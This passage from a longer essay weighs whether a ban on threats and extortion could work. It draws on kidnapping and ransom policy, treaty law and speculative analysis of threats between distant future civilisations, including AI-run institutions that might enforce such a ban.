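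Secret payments make all these comparisons less reliable. In the 1980s, the United States sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, against its own policy. Several European governments deny paying ransoms that journalists say they paid. If researchers record a secret payment as a refusal, the difference between paying and refusing will look smaller than it is. Kidnappers may also know about payments that researchers missed, or suspect payments that never happened.

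Jenkins points out that terrorists who take hostages can gain publicity, embarrass a government or use the hostages as shields, even if nobody pays. Alice gains nothing by mistreating animals after Bob refuses, so refusal may deter her more than it deters terrorists.

A partial ban on concessions may shift threats to targets the ban doesn't cover. When Argentina's government refused to negotiate in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. This case supports a rule that covers every possible target, though such a rule would be harder to enforce.

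In Jenkins's view, catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations seems to have reduced kidnapping most. This fits Baumann's suggestion in *Research priorities for preventing threats* that extortion is rare today mainly because it is illegal. But Jenkins bases his conclusion on historical cases and doesn't estimate how large the effect was. Some of the governments in these cases also used brutal methods. Argentina's kidnappings ended only after a military campaign that set out to destroy all opposition.

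### Italy's freeze on victims' assets

A government can try to make ransom payments impossible instead of punishing families for paying. A 1991 Italian law required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives. Kidnapping had almost disappeared by the late 1990s, so the law seems to have worked.

The yearly figures make this less certain. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of abductions by the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. There were about 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 but only about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, so most of the decline came before the law. They treat the freeze as one factor among several, including profits from drug trafficking and growing political pressure to stop the kidnappings. Some magistrates had also frozen families' assets before the law required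 it, which makes any before-and-after comparison less clear.

One of those early cases shows why a family might doubt that paying will end a threat. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988, and his family paid a billion lire that August. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and demanded more, at one point five billion. Casella escaped in January 1990, after police captured one of the kidnappers during a staged ransom payment.

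Detotto and colleagues (2012) tested whether the freeze affected how long kidnappings lasted, using data on 134 victims who survived abductions in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. These victims spent an average of 57 days in captivity. The freeze had no significant effect in the first analysis. But kidnappings had been getting longer over time, and once the researchers allowed for this trend, a kidnapping under the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day.

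This result is fragile because it depends on how the researchers modelled the trend, and only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. They also say that the law encouraged kidnappings of four days or less, which ended before the authorities could freeze anything. But the evidence for this is weak, because the effect they report is practically zero and smaller than its standard error, even though they mark it as significant.

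The study acknowledges two further limitations. It includes only kidnappings that took place, so it can't show how many the law prevented. It also relies on reported cases, and a family that wants to pay has a reason not to tell the police if doing so means losing access to its money. Suppose, for example, that the true number of kidnappings falls from 10 to 8 a year after a freeze, while the share that families report falls from 90 to 60 percent. The recorded number then falls from 9 to 4.8, so a 20 percent drop looks like a 47 percent drop.

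The study also left out 28 kidnappings in which the victim died, so it is a poor guide to the main danger of blocking payments, which is that the threatener carries out the threat. *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia entry by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, says that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less common but may affect how long victims are held and how many die.

Governments are now trying similar measures against ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws forbidding state and local government bodies to pay. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. All three measures leave most private companies free to pay, so attackers could respond as Argentina's guerrillas did. Since May 2025, Australia has instead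 required larger businesses to report any payment. This may discourage payments less than a ban would, but it should make them less secret.

### Treaties that forbid threats

States have also tried to forbid threats among themselves. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires all members to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states. Almost every state is a member, so this is probably the closest thing to a universal ban on threats, although it covers only threats of force. Reichberg and Syse explain that it has two exceptions, self-defence against an armed attack and enforcement by the Security Council. These exceptions address the apparent contradiction in enforcing a ban by defining who may still use force and when.

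Courts have seldom applied the rule to threats alone. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua did not break the rule. In 1996 it advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using that force would be, but it could not decide whether a state may threaten to use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake. In 2007 an arbitration tribunal ruled that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force when its navy ordered an oil rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed. The tribunal awarded Guyana no compensation.

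States have continued to make such threats. Reichberg and Syse say that ultimatums became less common after the Second World War but returned with the wars in Yugoslavia. Their examples include NATO's threat of air strikes during talks over Kosovo and American ultimatums to the Taliban and Saddam Hussein. Some of these threats may have been legally or morally justified, and a threat can sometimes prevent a war. Reichberg and Syse even argue that a state with good grounds for war may be obliged to threaten first, to give the other side a chance to back down. A complete ban on threats would remove that chance unless it also prevented the fighting.

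The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties instead voids treaties that a state obtained through coercion. Like returning an extorted asset, this removes the threatener's gain without punishing the target. It doesn't help if the threatener is strong enough to keep what it took.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter than the Charter about nuclear threats. Its parties may never use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, even in self-defence. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it came into force in January 2021. The treaty binds only its parties, which include none of the nine states with nuclear weapons and none of the NATO countries that rely on American weapons for protection.

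All nine states with nuclear weapons belong to the United Nations, so its Charter binds them. But five of them are permanent members of the Security Council, and each of those five can veto enforcement against itself. The Charter therefore covers the most powerful potential threateners but largely protects them from punishment. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes no exception for them, and they have not joined it.

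## Would the ban hold once territories are separate?

Member states of the United Nations can send inspectors or troops to one another within days because they share a planet, but groups that settle different galaxies could not. Having separate territories may spare these groups most quarrels over property, but they would still need a way to stop threats that exploit nosy preferences, which are preferences about what happens in other groups' territory.

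Bob's defences can't protect him from Alice's threat to mistreat the animals in her own galaxy, because she only has to send him a message to make it. To stop her from carrying it out, he would have to enter her territory, so strong territorial defences protect her as much as him.

Good defences remove some threats. Alice can no longer get anything by threatening to invade, because Bob can refuse her demand without worrying that she will take the asset anyway. But if her own defences stop Bob from seizing or damaging anything she owns, and she doesn't care what happens in his territory, he has nothing to deter her with.

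### Whether defence has the advantage in space

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers whether groups might one day be secure enough to ignore their competitors. The paper compares them to hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean. On the continents, farmers gradually took over hunter-gatherers' land, but for a long time nobody could reach the most isolated islands by ship. Distance might protect galaxies in the same way.

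An attacker would have to bring whatever it needed across millions of light years, while the defender could draw on the resources of a whole galaxy. Very fast spacecraft also need a great deal of energy, suffer more damage from collisions with dust than slower ones, and are hard to slow down on arrival (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

However, a missile doesn't need to slow down, and a fast one gives little warning. If it is launched from a million light years away and travels at 99 percent of the speed of light, the defender can see the launch only about 10,000 years before it arrives. If it travels at half the speed of light, the defender has a million years to prepare.

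In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, which surprises him. If they are wrong, he expects arms races, some of which no treaty could end. He imagines "locust-like" value systems, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most rivals would prefer smaller arsenals on both sides, so they have something to agree on, but locusts would be happy to keep building weapons.

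One commenter on the talk guessed there was about an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, but Assadi considers the long-run balance between attack and defence unclear. The commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could set it off, separate territories would not protect anyone.

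A ban has problems whether attack or defence is easy. If attack is easy, other groups can enforce the ban with weapons, but threats to invade become powerful again and the enforcers might turn to conquest. If defence is easy, no outside group can stop Alice from mistreating the animals, so the ban depends on institutions within her territory and on what she would lose by breaking it.

### A threat across a million light years

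Suppose that Alice and Bob live a million light years apart and that no signal can travel faster than light. If Alice makes a threat in year 0 and Bob refuses, the events unfold as follows:

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Alice sends the threat |
| 1 million | Bob receives it and sends his refusal |
| 2 million | Alice receives the refusal and carries out the threat |
| 3 million | Bob sees that she has done so |
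| 4 million | Bob's reaction reaches Alice |

When Bob reads the threat, his latest news of Alice is a million years old, and his answer will take another million years to arrive. Her commitment must therefore last two million years, and he can't check on it. If commitments like hers have an even chance of lapsing every 600,000 years, hers has just under a 10 percent chance of surviving, which is too low to make him yield in the 10/1/100 game. No human government has lasted even a hundredth of those two million years, although machines might.

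Bob must also believe that yielding will prevent the harm. Let *p* be the probability that the animals suffer if he refuses, and *r* the probability that they suffer even if he yields. He loses 100*p* on average by refusing and 10 + 100*r* by yielding, so he yields only if *p* is more than 10 percentage points above *r*.

Between neighbours, *r* may be close to zero, since Alice gains nothing by hurting animals after Bob has paid. Over two million years, though, her successors might forget the agreement, come to enjoy cruelty or make new demands. If Bob puts *p* at 45 percent and *r* at 40 percent, he refuses even though he thinks the harm is quite likely, because paying would reduce its probability by only five percentage points.

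Delay alone would not deter a patient group from making threats. Ord calculates that if humanity waited a million years before setting out for other galaxies, the volume of space it could reach would shrink by only about one part in 5,000. A group that plans on this scale may be willing to wait two million years for a concession.

Distance also limits what Bob can concede. He can send discoveries or designs at the speed of light. He can stay out of a galaxy that both of them want, or let Alice's settlers into his own, though they would need more than a million years to get there and he might have changed his mind by then. He can also change how he uses his own territory, such as by building monuments to Alice's god. This needs no transport, but Alice would value it only if she has nosy preferences too.

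Distance may therefore change which groups gain most from threats. Once all the galaxies in between are settled, a group that only wants more resources could get little from a target a million light years away, unless it had allies near the target to collect the concession. Long-distance threats would more often come from groups with strong views about how others should live. These groups are also easy to threaten, so they have a reason to support a ban.

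Bob's reaction to Alice's threat cannot reach her before year 2 million, but this delay alone would not let her break a ban with impunity, because a concession could not reach her any sooner. If Bob cuts off trade when he receives the threat, she finds out at the time when a concession could have arrived.

It is harder to punish Alice for carrying out the threat. The penalty arrives two million years after the act and may fall on people who had nothing to do with it. Military force would take even longer, because a fleet that left at half the speed of light when Bob saw her carry it out would not arrive until year 5 million. Only a group that lives much closer to Alice could stop her by force.

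### What the target can prove

Threats would be easier to detect than secret cruelty, which would be almost impossible to police at such distances. If Alice mistreated animals for her own purposes and hid it, people in other galaxies might never find out. But she can't hide a threat from Bob, because she has to convince him that it comes from her and that she has committed to carrying it out. Bob can keep whatever convinced him and forward it to others, who may find it convincing too.

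This makes a ban on threats much easier to monitor than a ban on cruelty. Inspectors could wait for complaints instead of searching every territory. A threatener could try to leave less evidence, but the target would then find the threat harder to believe. The argument fails if the threatener can prove their commitment to the target in a way that convinces nobody else.

The ban also fails if threats are easy to forge. An enemy of Alice could send Bob a threat in her name, or Bob could invent one to turn others against her. Assadi warns against assuming that future technology will favour honesty over deception. Any code that identified Alice's messages would also have to stay secret for millions of years.

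Suppose Carol lives a million light years from both Alice and Bob. Bob's complaint that Alice threatened him reaches Carol in year 2 million. If she asks Alice about it, the reply comes in year 4 million, and Alice will deny the threat whether or not she made it. Carol would learn more by studying the light from Alice's territory for signs of preparation.

How well this works depends on how many complaints are false. If Carol receives 80 genuine complaints and 20 forged ones, and judges nine in ten of each correctly, she acts on 72 genuine complaints and 2 forged ones. If forgery is so easy that she receives 800 forged complaints instead of 20, she acts on 80 forged ones, more than the 72 genuine ones. Forgers could therefore discredit the ban. Carol could wait until she sees Alice carry out the threat, but then she would never punish threats that succeed, because Alice has no need to carry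 those out.

Implied threats leave less evidence. If Alice builds the facilities where Bob can see them but never states a demand, he has no demand to show to others. Neighbours can exchange hints until they understand each other, but at this distance each clarification takes two million years. Bob might never work out what Alice wants, or might give up the wrong thing. Implied threats are therefore a smaller problem at long range, except where an old dispute makes the demand obvious.

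### When contact ends

Eventually even light will be unable to travel between distant territories, because space is expanding and galaxies that gravity does not hold together are moving apart at an increasing rate. According to Ord, a signal leaving Earth today could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and about three galaxies pass beyond this limit every year. A traveller who wanted to return could go only half as far.

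After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be cut off from the others. The Milky Way's group has 55 of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are reachable today. Ord stresses that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, which is not certain. They might not apply if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages two places could exchange before contact ends. Let *R* be the present distance between a home galaxy and a settlement, and let *v* be the settlers' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of one-way signals that can pass back and forth after the settlers arrive is

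*n* = *R*ₘₐₓ/*R* − 1/*v*

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the furthest distance that light leaving now could ever cover, about 16.6 billion light years in Olson's calculation. The first term is the number of times light could cross the gap if it started today, and the second subtracts the time that the settlers spend travelling.

The nearest large galaxy outside the Milky Way's group is about 6 million light years away, and the galaxy and the group could exchange roughly 2,770 signals. The Perseus–Pisces supercluster is 230 million light years away and could exchange about 70 signals with the group. A threat and its answer use one signal each, so at that distance Alice could make about 35 threats if she waited for each answer before making the next.

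Most of a large civilisation would be much further from home than this. Olson shows that the share of its final volume that can exchange at least *n* signals with the home galaxy is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. The table applies this to a settlement that threatens the home galaxy as soon as the settlers arrive:

| Speed of expansion | Threat can reach home | Answer can also return | Home can also see the execution |
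| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of light speed | 58% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% of light speed | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Close to light speed | 12.5% | 4% | 2% |

If expansion is fast, few settlements could ever extort anything from the home galaxy, but each would still have neighbours within range. Gravity holds the galaxies of a single group together, so contact among them never has to end, and people who share a group would need a ban that lasts as long as they do.

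Once Alice and Bob lose contact, she can get nothing more from him. If she is still free to choose, she has no reason to carry out her old threats, because doing so would leave her worse off by 1 and nobody outside her group would ever know. The danger comes from commitments she can't undo, such as machinery that will carry out the threats after contact ends, whatever she wants by then.

Harm done after contact ends could far exceed anything that came before. Ord expects that most computation could happen, and most lives could be lived, during the era of isolation. Bob would never see what Alice did then, because as her galaxy passed out of reach it would grow dimmer and events there would appear to slow down, never quite reaching the moment of separation. He could not find out whether she had carried out her threat or, if he had met her demand, whether she had kept her word. This gives him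 another reason to refuse late demands.

The ban would also become harder to enforce as the time left for signals ran out. To punish Alice for carrying out a threat, Bob needs two more signals, one to show him what she has done and one to carry his response. If there is time for only one, she can act without fear of punishment, and both of them can calculate in advance when that point will come.

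### Agreements built to outlast their makers

Punishment from outside would come late or never, so a lasting ban would probably have to operate inside every territory from the start. The parties could agree on it before they set out, when they might still be unsure who would have the advantage. Assadi discusses two ways to make such agreements binding.

Each party could deposit something valuable that it forfeits by breaking the agreement, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for environmental treaties. This works only while someone else controls the deposit, because if Alice's deposit is in her own galaxy, she can break the agreement and keep it.

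The rivals could instead jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further instructions. Every settlement ship could carry one with the power to stop the colony from making or carrying out threats. Each party would have to trust that the others had not tampered with the design.

Assadi illustrates how hard this may be with the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent to expert readers but contains a hidden trick. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two states use a program to check whether an object is really a nuclear weapon before one of them gets credit for dismantling it. The winning entry secretly changed how much data the program analysed, so a state could have passed off objects with very little nuclear material as weapons, dismantled those, and kept its real warheads.

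If Alice hid a similar flaw in the treaty bots, Bob might not discover it until her threat arrived. A correction would take a million years to reach her galaxy, and she would have no reason to install it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more optimistic about what is technically possible. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, they argue that if AI could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, institutions run by it could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

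Such an institution would keep many copies of its aims, perhaps as complete minds that could interpret them, and use error-correcting codes to prevent the copies from degrading. In a difficult case, it could start up fresh copies of an original mind whose values had not had time to drift, describe the case to them in different ways, and let them discuss it. It could also reset its AI workers regularly or, in the extreme, refuse to consider any argument that might change its values.

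Institutions of this kind could enforce a ban on threats despite the million-year delay, because each would apply the same rule in its own galaxy without needing to communicate. A few failures would also be tolerable. Suppose one galaxy in a million escaped control and devoted all its resources to carrying out threats. The future would lose only about 0.01 percent of its value by the formula 1 − (1 + *w*)*f*, even if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods.

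That calculation leaves out extortion. One uncontrolled galaxy could make demands of every other galaxy within range. The calculation also assumes that failures are rare, but if all the institutions were copies of one design, a hidden flaw could affect every galaxy at once.

Setting up the institutions might be harder than preserving them. Finnveden and colleagues claim that the institutions are feasible, not likely. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create one and give it the means to defend itself. The institution might have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival or leaving to colonise empty space.

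A ban on threats would depend especially on control over who leaves, because any group that escaped could threaten the rest from outside. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, meaning it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Alice could use the same methods, backup copies and error correction, to preserve a commitment to threaten Bob for a trillion years. If she had already made such a commitment when she signed the ban, her signature would not undo it, so the parties would have to inspect one another for existing commitments before signing.

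### Loss of trade and joint action

Without institutions like these, other regions could still refuse to deal with a group that made threats. Suppose Alice gains 1 from each trading partner in the time it takes to send a message and get a reply. If targets yield 95 percent of the time, a committed threat gains her 9.45 on average. She would lose more than that after ten such periods if only Bob stopped trading with her, and she would lose 20 in the first period if twenty partners stopped.

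When fewer than ten exchanges remain before contact ends, Bob's boycott can no longer make the threat unprofitable. Others would then have to join it, but they would also be running out of time to coordinate.

A boycott also works only if Alice has trade to lose. Forethought expects groups in a technologically advanced future to have many reasons to trade, such as valuing different places or natural resources. But they could make most of these trades when they first divided up the territory. After that, distant regions might exchange little except information, and Alice might decide she could do without it.

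A violator's trading partners would also lose from a boycott, so many would leave it to others unless they feared they might be threatened next. The regions could agree in advance to boycott anyone who kept trading with a violator. This would make cheating less attractive, but it would also make forged complaints more damaging, since one forgery could cut off many innocent regions.

The regions might also be able to use force together when none of them could alone. Even if defence has the advantage, twenty galaxies might overwhelm one. But they would need to keep their fleets ready for millions of years, and Alice might see those fleets as a threat against her.

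### Parties that never signed

Even if every group descended from humanity kept the ban, others might never have agreed to it. Finnveden and colleagues treat alien civilisations as the main exception to their argument about dominance, because aliens might already be more powerful at first contact. Assadi notes in a footnote that the coordination problem would recur whenever civilisations from different planets met. Some newcomers might sign, but nobody could expect Carlsmith's locusts to give up anything that helped them grow. Some threats might even come from parties that Bob could never contact and knew only by prediction. He might reason that a civilisation beyond his horizon will create suffering unless he behaves as it would wish, and that it has predicted how he will respond. No treaty could bind that civilisation, and Bob would have no message to show anyone. But he would have to guess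 whether it exists, what it wants and whether its conduct depends on his. For every such civilisation he can imagine, he can imagine another that wants the opposite, so he has much less reason to give in than when Alice sends him a demand.
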